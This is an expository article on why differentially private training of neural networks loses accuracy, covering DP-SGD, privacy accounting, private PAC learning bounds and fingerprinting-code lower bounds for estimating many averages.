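# Why differentially private training of neural networks loses accuracy: sample complexity and memorisation

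## What differential privacy promises and how a network is trained under it

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the result of a computation. Computer scientists developed it in the 2000s for statistics drawn from sensitive databases, such as hospital records. They later applied it to neural networks, where the result is the trained model. So far, networks trained under differential privacy have predicted less accurately than the same networks trained without it. A recent example is VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that Google trained under differential privacy from start to finish. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) estimate in *VaultGemma* that it is about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

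Part of that loss may be unavoidable, and part may come from how people currently train private models. Separating the two requires knowing precisely what the guarantee covers and how the training works.

### The definition

Take a randomised procedure A that turns a dataset into an output, which could be a published average or all the parameters of a network. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if they differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

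Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Differential privacy guarantees that a person's taking part in a study can multiply the probability of any outcome they might fear by at most e^ε, and add at most δ on top. ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. Because ε is an exponent, budgets that look similar can give very different guarantees.

| ε | e^ε | Highest confidence an observer can reach from even odds (δ = 0) |
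|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. If an observer initially thinks a given record is equally likely to be in the data or not, then after seeing the output their confidence in either answer can be at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 8 this limit is so high that the definition alone rules out very little, although a real attacker may not reach it. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) reports that analysts usually choose ε below 1 for simple database statistics, while deep learning practitioners usually accept anything up to 10.

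The δ term allows for rare failures and has to be very small. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, shows why with a deliberately bad procedure that, with probability one half, publishes a random person's full row. On a dataset of n people, this satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ of about 1/(2n), even though it is clearly not private. Practitioners therefore set δ far below 1/n. The Gaussian noise used in network training fails more gradually, because where the stated ε does not hold, a somewhat larger ε still does.

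The guarantee still allows anyone to learn about people in general. If a study links smoking to lung cancer, anyone who knows that you smoke can infer that your risk is higher. Vadhan does not count this as a breach, since the study would have found the same thing without your data. This matters for accuracy because a private model can still learn any pattern that many records share, although it is restricted in learning whatever depends on a single record.

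### What counts as one record

The guarantee above depends on what counts as a record, a choice called the privacy unit. A record might be one training example, or everything that one user contributed. In *event-level privacy*, as defined by the US standards agency NIST, the unit is a single event, such as one transaction. For VaultGemma, the unit was a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), which Google's engineers made by splitting longer documents and packing shorter ones together.

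Papers also differ in how they change the record. Some compare datasets with and without it, some blank it out, and some replace it with an arbitrary other record. Ponomareva and colleagues note that the replacement definition is roughly twice as strong as the other two at the same ε. Comparing two published budgets therefore requires knowing the unit and the convention behind each.

A person whose data fill several records gets weaker protection, which the group privacy rule quantifies. If a procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private for one record, then for ℓ records ε becomes ℓε and δ becomes at most ℓ · e^(ℓε) · δ. Ponomareva and colleagues give an example in which each user contributes up to 20 examples. A guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ per example becomes ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ per user. The per-user bound guarantees almost nothing, because e^40 is above 10¹⁷.

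The same arithmetic applies to VaultGemma, for which Sinha and colleagues state ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sequence. Their sampling could draw one document up to seven times, and they count repeated sequences as separate units. For a short document that appeared in seven sequences, group privacy gives only ε = 14 and δ of about 0.0009. Seven draws is the maximum, and most of their sources supplied a document fewer than three times.

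### Why budgets add up

An organisation rarely uses data only once. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer that pays for health benefits and sees a regularly updated count of employees receiving prenatal care. If the count rises by one on the day a new employee starts, the employer learns that she is pregnant, which it could not have learned from either day's count alone.

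Differential privacy handles this through composition. If k independent computations on the same data each have budget ε, the combination has a budget of at most kε. When δ = 0, this follows because the probability of seeing all k outputs is the product of the separate probabilities. Each of those changes by at most a factor of e^ε between neighbours, so the product changes by at most a factor of e^(kε). Steinke compares the total budget to a sum of money that a designer divides among the parts of a system, so giving one part more to improve its accuracy leaves less for the others.

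Adding up the ε values often overstates the privacy loss. The loss reaches the full kε only if all k outputs favour the same conclusion, either that the record is present or that it is absent. Because the noise is random, some outputs favour one conclusion and some the other, and they partly cancel. Vadhan proves that, with a slightly larger δ, the total grows in proportion to √k instead of k, apart from a logarithmic factor. The difference is large for network training, which uses its data many thousands of times.

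### One number costs little

It would be natural to suppose that hiding each individual must always blur the result badly. For a single statistic this is usually false.

Suppose an analyst asks n people a yes-or-no question and wants to publish the fraction who said yes. Changing one answer moves the fraction by at most 1/n. The analyst can hide a shift of that size by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. If the noise has scale 1/(εn), its density changes by a factor of at most e^ε over a distance of 1/n, as the definition requires. The average size of the noise is also 1/(εn).

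The survey already has sampling error because it covers only n people from the population. The standard error of the fraction is about 1/(2√n) when opinion is evenly split, and smaller otherwise.

| People surveyed | ε | Privacy noise, 1/(εn) | Sampling error, 1/(2√n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

In the large survey, the privacy noise is a fiftieth of the sampling error, which would be present even without privacy. In the small one, with a strict privacy budget, the noise is twice the sampling error and ruins the estimate. The two are equal at n = 4/ε², which is 4 people at ε = 1 and 400 people at ε = 0.1. Above that size, the privacy noise keeps shrinking relative to the sampling error, because the noise falls as 1/n and the sampling error only as 1/√n.

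A network, however, has millions or billions of parameters, and training adjusts all of them thousands of times using the same data.

### Training a network privately

Ordinary training aims to lower the loss, which measures how badly a network's predictions miss on the training examples. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a random batch of examples at each step and computes the gradient, the direction of parameter change that would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

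In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) limited the influence of each example during training and added noise at each step. They explain that adding noise only to the finished parameters fails because, in general, nobody has a useful bound on how far one example can move them, and noise large enough for the worst case would destroy the model. Others had already added noise to SGD, but the version by Abadi et al. had a much better way of adding up the privacy loss across training steps, and it became the standard algorithm, DP-SGD.

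Let N be the number of training examples, L the intended batch size, C the clipping length and σ the noise multiplier. Each step of DP-SGD runs as follows.

1. Sample a batch. Every example enters independently with probability q = L/N, so the actual batch size varies around L.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each example in the batch. Ordinary SGD needs only their average, so this takes extra computation.
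3. Clip. If an example's gradient is longer than C, shrink it to length C and keep its direction. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.4 stays as it is.
4. Sum the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, and divide by L.
5. Update the parameters by moving them against this noisy average, by an amount that the learning rate sets.
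6. Account for the privacy that the step has used up, and stop before the total exceeds the budget.

*Adversary Instantiation* (2021) notes that the update differs from ordinary SGD only in its clipping and noise. As in the survey, the two work together. Clipping ensures that adding or removing an example, however unusual, changes the sum of the gradients by at most C, and noise proportional to C then hides the change. Later computations on the noisy gradients preserve the guarantee if they don't use the data again, so it also covers the final model.

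After the division by L, each coordinate of the average carries noise of σC/L. The noise-batch ratio is σ/L, the part that does not depend on the clipping length C. VaultGemma was trained for 100,000 steps with a noise multiplier of about 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 sequences, giving a ratio of roughly 1.2 in a million. Very large batches reduce the noise in the average, but they take more compute and put each example into more batches, which uses up the privacy budget faster.

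Random sampling gives some privacy protection by itself, because an example that is not in the batch cannot affect that training step. Abadi and colleagues used this in a method for the accounting in step 6, which they named the moments accountant. It tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss rather than adding up a single ε per step. The privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probabilities under two neighbouring datasets. With suitable noise, the total ε grows roughly in proportion to q√T/σ, where T is the number of steps, so taking four times as many steps roughly doubles ε.

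For batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues obtained ε ≈ 1.26, where the best earlier composition theorem gave 9.34 for the same algorithm and noise. Because the earlier proof was loose, developers with a fixed privacy budget had been adding far more noise than the guarantee required. Later researchers have tightened the analysis further, and *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) surveys several newer accountants.

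Some of the accuracy loss may be avoidable. The usual analysis of DP-SGD assumes an observer who sees the noisy gradient from every step and may know, or even control, every other record in the training set. Most people who receive a model see only its final parameters. If those reveal less than the whole sequence of gradients, some of the noise is unnecessary when only the final model is released. The results also depend heavily on settings, which *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* lists as the clipping length, noise multiplier, learning rate, batch size and even the activation function (the simple non-linear operation inside each layer). A badly tuned private run will make the accuracy loss from privacy look larger than it is.

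### How to measure the loss, and where it might come from

Theorists usually measure the effect of privacy on a learner by the increase in its sample complexity, which is the number of training examples it needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence. In the survey, reducing the sampling error to 0.01 takes 2,500 people. Reducing the privacy noise to 0.01 takes 100 people at ε = 1 and 1,000 at ε = 0.1, so a sample of 2,500 meets both requirements at either ε. For harder problems, privacy can require many more examples than sampling error does.

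One reason is that Vadhan and others define a private learner as one that must be accurate only on data that fit its assumptions, for instance that some rule in a known class produced all the labels, but must be private on every possible dataset. This is sensible, since a wrong assumption about the world should reduce accuracy and not expose anyone. But the learner then loses accuracy to protect people in situations that may never arise.

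The other measure is excess error, which compares learners on a fixed amount of data. It is a learner's error minus the lowest error that any learner, private or not, could reach on the same problem with the same data. Suppose the best possible classifier of some set of photographs would get 4% wrong, an ordinary network gets 5% wrong and a private one gets 10% wrong. The private network's excess error is 6 percentage points, and the ordinary network's is 1. In practice nobody knows the lowest possible error, so experimenters report the difference between the two networks, which here is 5 percentage points.

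Informally, a model has memorised an example if it handles that example well only because the example was in its training set. The most familiar case is a language model that reproduces a passage of its training text word for word. A classifier can also memorise a label, as when it correctly names the bird in an odd photograph but would have got it wrong without training on that photograph. Differential privacy directly limits both kinds of memorisation. If a model trained without the photograph would give the right name with probability 1%, then at ε = 1 and negligible δ, training on it can raise that probability to at most 2.7%. This limit is desirable when the example is someone's medical record, but it hinders learning when the photograph is the model's only example of a species.

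A private network can therefore be less accurate than an ordinary one for three reasons. First, some tasks need more examples under differential privacy, whatever the algorithm, and a larger dataset can recover the lost accuracy. Second, a private model cannot memorise individual records, so when much of the data consists of one-of-a-kind examples, it will get similar cases wrong. More data help only if they include further examples of the same kind. Third, the current algorithm, DP-SGD, may distort the gradients more than the guarantee requires, or its accounting may overstate how much information leaks. A better method could then recover accuracy with the same data and privacy budget.

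The first two overlap somewhat, because no learner with a small ε can memorise single examples. They are still worth distinguishing, because the accuracy lost on rare cases is concentrated on particular inputs, and often on particular groups of people, and may barely change the average.

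## Worst-case theory: how many examples a private learner of classification rules needs

Theorists study how much of the accuracy loss is unavoidable by asking how many examples any private learner would need, even with unlimited computing time. Most of their results concern rules that label each input 0 or 1, and use the probably approximately correct (PAC) model of learning.

In this model, an unknown rule from a known class H labels inputs that come from an unknown distribution. The learner sees n labelled examples and outputs a rule. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − β, its rule mislabels at most a fraction α of new inputs from the same distribution. It must succeed for every true rule in H and every input distribution.

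Suppose a disease affects exactly those patients whose blood reading is above some cut-off. A rule of this kind is called a threshold. If a computer stores readings as 32-bit numbers, there are 2^32 possible cut-offs. A simple learner takes as its cut-off the highest reading among the healthy patients it has seen, so it errs only on healthy patients whose readings lie between its cut-off and the true one. Those patients make up more than a fraction α of the population only if all n examples missed a range of readings that holds more than α of all patients, which has probability at most (1 − α)^n. For α = 0.1, 29 examples keep this probability below β = 0.05, however many bits each reading has.

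Without privacy, the number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension of H, the size of the largest set of inputs that H can label in every possible way. Thresholds can label a single reading either way, but no threshold labels the lower of two readings sick and the higher one healthy, so their VC dimension is 1. The lecture slides *Private Learning 1* (2016) give the general bounds. Up to constant factors, (VC · log(1/α) + log(1/β))/α examples are enough, and (VC + log(1/β))/α are necessary. Neither bound depends on the number of rules in H, which may be infinite.

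The simple threshold learner is not private, because its cut-off is some patient's exact reading.

### A private learner for any finite class

*What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) introduced private PAC learning, which requires a PAC learner to be differentially private on every possible dataset. The paper proved that every finite class H of classification rules has a private learner. This learner uses the exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar had developed for designing auctions. The mechanism scores each rule h in H by q(h), the number of training examples that h labels correctly, and then picks one rule at random, choosing h with probability proportional to exp(ε · q(h)/2).

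This is private because changing one example changes every score by at most 1. Each rule's weight therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and so does the total weight. The probability of picking any given rule then changes by a factor of at most e^ε, which satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0.

It is also accurate. The true rule labels all n examples correctly. A rule that gets more than αn of them wrong is less likely than the true rule by a factor of at least exp(εαn/2). Since H contains at most |H| such rules, the probability of picking any of them is at most |H| · exp(−εαn/2), a bound that Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer (2014) state in *Characterizing the Sample Complexity of Private Learners*. Setting it equal to β gives

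n = 2 ln(|H|/β) / (αε).

For the blood readings, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.05 as before:

| Guarantee | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|
| No privacy | 29 |
| ε = 1 | 504 |
| ε = 0.1 | 5,036 |

The argument behind the two private figures limits mistakes only on the training examples. Averaging it over the random draw of patients extends it to new patients and raises the figures to 640 and 5,163.

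Most of this sample requirement comes from the number of possible cut-offs. The logarithm in the formula is 25.2, of which the 2^32 cut-offs contribute 22.2. The mechanism has to give every bad rule some probability of being picked, and with more than four billion rules, these small probabilities can add up to a large chance of picking a bad one.

A private learner can sometimes learn from fewer examples by choosing from a shorter list of rules. An example is the class H of rules that each label a single input 1 and everything else 0. With δ = 0, a learner that must output a rule from H needs on the order of log|H| examples. A learner that can output other rules can first draw a short random list of them, each labelling a small random fraction of inputs 1, without looking at the data. With high probability, the all-zero rule or one of the random rules is close enough to the true rule, and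 the exponential mechanism can choose among them. The number of examples needed then does not depend on the number of possible inputs. Beimel and colleagues proved that, when δ = 0, the logarithm of the size of the smallest such list determines the private sample complexity of any class, up to constant factors.

No such shortcut exists for thresholds. For each cut-off t, take a dataset in which half the patients have reading t and are healthy, and half have the next reading up and are sick. Only the cut-off t fits this dataset. Changing n records turns any of these datasets into any other, so by group privacy the probability of any output changes by at most a factor of e^(εn). If a learner finds the right cut-off with probability 0.95 on each dataset, then on any one dataset it must output each of the 2^32 cut-offs with probability at least 0.95 · e^(−εn). These probabilities cannot sum to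 more than 1, so n must be at least about 22/ε. This argument covers learners that output a threshold. According to Joseph's (2020) survey, *Differentially Private PAC Learning*, Vitaly Feldman and David Xiao proved a lower bound of the same order for learners that may output any rule.

### Allowing a small δ

The argument above fails for any positive δ, however small, because group privacy then adds a term that grows with the number of changed records. Learning thresholds then takes far fewer examples. The number can be as low as the order of (log*|X|)^1.5, where |X| is the number of possible readings, according to Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-efficient proper PAC learning with approximate differential privacy*.

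The function log* counts how many times one must take the base-2 logarithm of a number to reach 1 or less. Starting from 2^32, the results are 32, 5, 2.3, 1.2 and 0.3, so log* is 5. It is also 5 for the number of atoms in the observable universe, and for 2^65,536, which has almost 20,000 digits.

Alon, Livni and colleagues (2019) proved in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* that private learning of thresholds takes at least a constant times log*|X| examples, so this slow growth is unavoidable. Their theorem assumes an error and failure probability of 1/16, ε = 0.1, and δ below roughly 1/(n² log n). If the set of possible readings is infinite, log* has no upper limit, so no number of examples is enough for a private learner, although a few dozen would still be enough without privacy.

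Their proof begins with Ramsey theory, the study of the regular patterns that every sufficiently large structure must contain. For any learner, there is a large subset of readings on which its prediction for a new patient depends almost entirely on how many training examples have lower readings. As the reading rises, an accurate learner must switch from mostly predicting healthy to mostly predicting sick, so its probability of predicting sick must jump by at least about 1/(4n) at some training example.

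If that one example moves within a wide gap between its neighbours, the jump moves with it, so anyone who saw enough independent outputs of the learner could find the example by binary search. But each move changes only one record, so privacy requires the learner to produce nearly the same outputs on all these datasets. The two requirements conflict unless the regular subset has at most about 2^(n²) readings, ignoring logarithms in the exponent. Ramsey theory guarantees a regular subset of roughly the size obtained by taking the logarithm of |X| n times, and combining the two limits gives the log* bound.

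### From thresholds to every class

Alon and colleagues extended the result to other classes using the Littlestone dimension, which is defined by a game. An adversary presents inputs one at a time, the learner guesses each label, and the adversary then reveals the correct one. At least one rule in H must fit all the labels revealed so far. The Littlestone dimension, d, is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can force.

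With thresholds, the adversary can ask about the middle reading and declare any guess wrong. Half the cut-offs still fit that answer, so the adversary repeats this on the remaining half. With 2^32 cut-offs, this forces 32 mistakes, so d = 32 although the VC dimension is 1. If readings can be any real number, the adversary can force mistakes without limit, so d is infinite. For a finite class H, d is at least the VC dimension and at most log₂|H|.

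A theorem by Saharon Shelah implies that every class of Littlestone dimension d contains a copy of the thresholds on about log d points. Learning such a class privately therefore takes at least on the order of log* d examples, and is impossible if d is infinite.

In 2020, Mark Bun, Roi Livni and Shay Moran proved the converse, that a private learner exists for every class with finite d. They constructed a learner that outputs exactly the same rule with at least some fixed probability each time it is trained on a fresh sample. Each person affects only one batch, so a private algorithm can run this learner on many separate batches of people and publish a rule that came up often. *Private and Online Learnability are Equivalent* (Alon, Bun and colleagues, 2022) combined the two results to show that a class can be learned privately exactly when a learner can limit its mistakes in the game.

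Every finite class has finite d, so the practical question is how the number of examples grows with d, which this equivalence does not answer. The repeated rule in the 2020 proof may come up very rarely, so the learner needs a number of examples doubly exponential in d. Ghazi and colleagues reduced this to the order of d⁶. Lyu's *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited* (2025) reduced it to d⁵, and Moran and Yan's *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* to d log d in October 2026.

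| Result | Growth with d | Value at d = 32, ignoring constants and smaller factors |
|---|---|---|
| Bun, Livni and Moran | doubly exponential | a number with over a billion digits |
| Ghazi and colleagues | d⁶ | 1.1 billion |
| Lyu | d⁵ | 34 million |
| Moran and Yan | d log d | 160 |

For thresholds, none of these improves on the exponential mechanism, which needs only on the order of log|H| examples. They help when d is far smaller than log|H|, especially when H is infinite.

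Ghazi and colleagues made the biggest single improvement. The earlier learner narrowed down its candidate rules in d rounds until one remained, and each round multiplied the number of examples it needed. Their learner stops earlier, when the set of remaining candidates is stable enough for it to publish a rule based on that set.

Moran and Yan returned to the exponential mechanism, which needs a fixed list of candidates. An infinite class does not provide one. A learner could build the list from the training data, but then removing one person might remove a candidate, and publishing that candidate would reveal that the person was in the data.

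They illustrate their solution with rules that label a vector 1 if it lies in a hidden line, plane or higher-dimensional subspace through the origin. Each candidate is a subspace spanned by some of the positive examples. Its score is the number of positive examples it contains, and it gets a larger bonus if it has fewer dimensions. If removing one example makes a candidate disappear, the remaining examples inside it span a subspace with one dimension fewer. This smaller candidate has nearly the same score and a larger bonus, so the mechanism was already much more likely to pick it. The total probability of picking a candidate that could disappear stays below δ. Moran and Yan found a similar ranking for every class of finite Littlestone dimension.

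No bound that depends only on d could be much better. For some classes, such as all possible rules on d inputs, the VC dimension also equals d, so even an ordinary learner needs on the order of d examples.

### The log-star conjecture

That still left open how many examples a private learner needs for classes with small VC dimension and large Littlestone dimension. Thresholds are one such class, and with a small δ they can be learned with only slightly more than log* d examples. Several researchers conjectured that for any class, the number needed is at most polynomial in the VC dimension and log* d. Chao Yan proved this in 2025 for classes of VC dimension 1. In *Invited Open Problem* (2026), Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia asked whether privacy makes PAC learning much harder, given how little evidence there was for a large gap.

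Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026) refuted the conjecture in November 2026, in *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning*. For every Littlestone dimension d ≥ 4, they constructed a class of VC dimension 2 that an ordinary learner can learn from a constant number of examples. A private learner with ε = 1 and δ = n^(−1.1) needs at least on the order of d log d examples, even if it may output any rule. This matches Moran and Yan's upper bound up to a constant factor. Stemmer and Tsfadia obtained their first constructions and proofs through long exchanges with the AI models ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and then simplified them.

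Their construction can be pictured as a large stack of sheets with one straight line on each. The true rule fixes all the lines. Each input consists of a sheet's name, a point on that sheet and a list of numbers. Its label is 1 if the list is correct and the point is on the line, and 0 otherwise. A sheet's name is a set of words, and one sheet is inside another if its set is contained in the other's. The correct list for a sheet specifies how to move points to that sheet from any sheet inside it. Two points determine a line, and the sheets are arranged so that, among any three inputs that could all be labelled 1, some two determine the label of the third. This keeps the VC dimension at 2. The Littlestone dimension is large because an adversary can work outwards through the sheets, and each new sheet adds a number that was not in the earlier lists.

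The training examples all come from one hidden chain of m = d − 2 sheets, each inside the next. Half of the examples are blanks. The learner sees the names of the sheets in its sample, but many different chains could contain those sheets. An easier task is to name any word that belongs to the last and largest sheet. Without privacy, one example is enough for this, because every word in its sheet's name also belongs to the last sheet.

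With privacy, the same task is hard. Every word in the last sheet first appears at some level of the chain. Suppose all examples from that level are erased. Even someone who knew every other sheet would face (m + 1)⁴ equally likely possibilities for the missing one, each adding different words, so the chance of naming a word that first appears there is at most 1 in (m + 1)⁴. Putting the erased examples back multiplies this chance by at most e for each example, plus a small amount for δ. With only one or two examples per level, the chance stays tiny at every level. Success takes on the order of log m examples per level, or m log m in total.

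Stemmer and Tsfadia then show that an accurate classifier reveals such a word. They choose the lines and lists themselves, train the private learner on the resulting examples, and test its classifier against altered versions of the true rule. The tests eliminate every sheet that shares no word with the last sheet, and the remaining sheets contain enough information to spell out one of the last sheet's words. An accurate private classifier trained on too few examples could therefore be used to solve a task that privacy makes impossible.

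### What this means for neural networks

These theorems show that privacy alone can increase the number of examples a task needs, in some cases without limit. They are much less informative about the size of this increase for neural networks.

Computers store each parameter in a fixed number of bits, so a network can represent only finitely many rules. Nissim and colleagues make the same point about any realistic class of rules. The impossibility theorem for infinite domains therefore never strictly applies, and the exponential mechanism could in principle learn any network privately.

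Privacy moderately increases the worst-case number of examples needed to train a single artificial neuron that outputs 0 or 1. Such a neuron computes a halfspace, a rule that divides its inputs with a flat boundary. With k inputs and 16 bits per parameter, the class H of halfspaces has at most 2^(16(k+1)) members and VC dimension k + 1. Because log₂|H| is at most 16 times the VC dimension, privacy multiplies the worst-case number of examples by at most a constant times 16/ε. The same holds for any network with 16-bit parameters whose VC dimension is at least a constant fraction of its number of parameters. The lower bounds that grow with the number of parameters come from a different task, estimating many numbers at once.

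Other results on halfspaces avoid the dependence on the precision of the parameters. For inputs with k coordinates that can each take G values, Karni and Tsfadia (2026), in *Private Component-by-Component Learning*, reduce the number of examples a private learner needs from the order of k^5.5 · log* G to k^2.5 · log* G, ignoring smaller factors. An ordinary learner needs the order of k. The best lower bound for a private learner that may output any rule is k + log* G, so better proofs may close much of the remaining gap.

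The hard classes of Stemmer and Tsfadia are also far too large for any real network to contain. Their construction gives even the smallest one, with d = 4, more than 2^(10^154) rules, whereas a network with a billion 16-bit parameters has at most 2^(1.6 × 10^10) settings. Stemmer and Tsfadia also built smaller hard classes of VC dimension 2, for which the number of examples grows as log log log|H|. For a class with as many rules as that network has settings, the triple logarithm is about 5. More compact hard classes may exist, and no one has ruled out that real networks resemble them.

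The absolute numbers these bounds give are a poor guide to how much accuracy private training loses, because they are far too high even for training without privacy. For a billion 16-bit parameters, with α = 0.1 and ε = 1, the exponential mechanism's formula gives about 220 billion examples. The corresponding bound for a non-private learner, ln(|H|/β)/α, gives 110 billion, but networks of this size trained without privacy classify well after far fewer.

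One reason is that a PAC learner must handle every possible distribution, while a network has to handle only one. The hardness of learning thresholds privately depends on this requirement. Alon, Bun and colleagues point out that no single distribution is hard for every private learner, so their proof has to tailor the distribution to the learner. If a hospital already knew how blood readings were distributed, it could choose from about 20 cut-offs, with 5% of patients between neighbouring cut-offs. The exponential mechanism would then choose among 20 rules instead of 2^32, however finely the machine measured. Halfspaces can also be learned privately, even with real-valued inputs, if few cases lie close to the boundary.

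Another limitation of these theorems is that they ignore computing time. The exponential mechanism has to score every rule in H, which is infeasible when there are 2^(1.6 × 10^10) of them, and Moran and Yan do not claim that their learner is efficient either. *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (Bun, Cohen and Desai, 2024) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no general method can convert every efficient learner for the mistake game into an efficient private one.

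A usable algorithm may therefore need more examples than privacy requires, as Kasiviswanathan and colleagues showed with a task in which each input is a string of k bits and the label indicates whether the number of ones in a secret set of positions is odd. An ordinary learner can find the positions by solving linear equations from on the order of k examples. Their private learner needs only about 1/ε times as many and takes about as long to run. But an algorithm that uses only approximate averages of the data needs a number of averages that grows exponentially with k. DP-SGD is similar because it uses only noisy averages of clipped gradients, so it would probably fail on this task at any realistic scale, even though an efficient private learner exists.

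## Worst-case theory: the price of estimating many numbers at once

Training a network involves estimating many numbers from the same data. At each step, DP-SGD estimates an average gradient, which has one coordinate for every parameter. Theorists know almost exactly how the accuracy lost to privacy grows with the number of averages being estimated. From here on, d stands for this number, not the Littlestone dimension.

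### From one average to d averages

Suppose the survey has d yes-or-no questions instead of one, and n people answer all of them. Replacing one person can change every average by 1/n. If the d averages are the coordinates of a point, the point moves by at most √d/n.

The analyst adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each average. An observer then tries to work out from the noisy averages whether a particular person's answers are in the data. Each average gives a little evidence, of size about 1/(ns). These pieces partly cancel, as privacy losses do under composition, so the total is about √d/(ns) and not d/(ns). Keeping it below ε except with probability δ requires, for ε up to 1, noise of about

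s = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · √d/(εn).

For a fixed amount of noise, n must therefore grow in proportion to √d, compared with only log d without privacy. In the non-private case, the probability that any one average is badly wrong falls exponentially as n rises, so a few more people are enough to keep many more averages accurate.

The table assumes ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. It gives the number of people needed to keep every average within 0.05 of the truth with 95% probability, first with sampling error alone and then with privacy noise alone.

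| Questions, d | People needed for sampling error | People needed for privacy noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 740 | 370 |
| 10,000 | 2,600 | 69,000 |
| 1 million | 3,500 | 810,000 |
| 1 billion | 4,900 | 30 million |

For a billion questions, privacy needs about 6,000 times as many people as sampling error does.

### Why no other method avoids the cost

Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2018) proved in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* that no private algorithm can do much better than adding noise to every average. Any private algorithm that estimates d averages to within 1/3 needs on the order of √d people in its dataset, up to logarithmic factors.

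Their proof uses fingerprinting codes, which Dan Boneh and James Shaw invented to trace pirated content. A distributor hides a different string of bits, a codeword, in each customer's copy. Several customers may combine their copies to make a pirated one, but wherever all their codewords have the same bit, the pirated copy must have that bit too. A tracing procedure can then use the pirated copy to identify at least one of the customers who made it, and it almost never identifies an innocent one.

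Bun and colleagues use such a code against a supposedly private and accurate algorithm:

1. Give each of n people a codeword of length d, and treat its bits as their answers to d questions.
2. Run the algorithm on these answers and round each estimated average to 0 or 1.
3. Wherever all n people have the same bit, the true average is exactly 0 or 1, so an estimate within 1/3 of it rounds to that bit. The rounded estimates therefore look like a pirated copy that these n people made.
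4. Run the tracing procedure, which names someone in the data. At least one person must have a probability of roughly 1/n or more of being named.
5. Replace that person's answers with unrelated ones. The person is now innocent, so the procedure should almost never name them. But privacy allows the probability to fall only by a factor of e^ε, apart from δ, so it is still far too high.

This contradiction rules out the algorithm whenever a code of length d exists for n people. Gábor Tardos constructed codes of length about n², up to logarithmic factors, so the algorithm needs data from at least about √d people.

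The square comes from the tracing procedure, which scores each person by how closely the estimates agree with their codeword. With a suitable code, any accurate estimates must agree slightly with the data behind them. This adds about 1/n per question to a typical contributor's score, or about d/n over d questions. An outsider's agreements and disagreements mostly cancel, leaving a random score of size about √d. Contributors stand out once d/n exceeds √d, which happens when d exceeds n².

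The same lower bound holds when the people are a random sample from a population and their answers to different questions are independent. The bound therefore does not rely on a contrived dataset, although there must be d separate things to learn.

Steinke and Ullman (2015), in *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy*, worked out the exact effect of δ. For an average error of α per question, they proved that n must be at least on the order of

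√(d · log(1/δ))/(αε).

Gaussian noise matches this lower bound up to a constant factor. The proof of the bound copies every record k times before running the private algorithm, so that n records hold the data of only n/k people. By group privacy, each person still has some protection if k is about log(1/δ), and the tracing argument then applies to this smaller group. Reducing δ from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ increases the required number of people by only about 41%. But with δ = 0, the number needed grows in proportion to d instead of √d.

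### Fitting a convex model

Fitting a model's parameters can be as hard as estimating averages, even though the parameters are usually not averages of the data. Theorists know most about convex losses, for which a straight line segment between any two points on the loss's graph never dips below it. Linear and logistic regression have convex losses, so gradient descent on them cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

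Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, studied convex losses that are also Lipschitz, which means that no example's gradient can exceed a fixed length. They required the parameters to stay within a region of fixed diameter. If the maximum gradient length and the diameter are both 1, the best private algorithm has an average training loss above the minimum by about

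√d/(εn),

up to logarithmic factors. If they are not 1, the excess loss is multiplied by both.

For the upper bound, Bassily and colleagues ran noisy stochastic gradient descent for n² steps. Each step uses one randomly chosen example, which is why so many steps fit within the privacy budget.

The lower bound uses a loss that is lowest when the parameters point in the same direction as the average record. Any model with a low loss must then roughly reveal all d averages, so the fingerprinting bound applies. The loss is linear in the parameters, so the bound can apply in full even to very simple training problems.

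Loss on new data also includes sampling error. Later researchers showed that the best possible excess loss is about 1/√n + √d/(εn) in this case, which *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) gives as the optimal rate up to logarithmic factors. The two terms compare as follows when ε = 1, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| Parameters, d | Records, n | Sampling term, 1/√n | Privacy term, √d/(εn) |
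|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |

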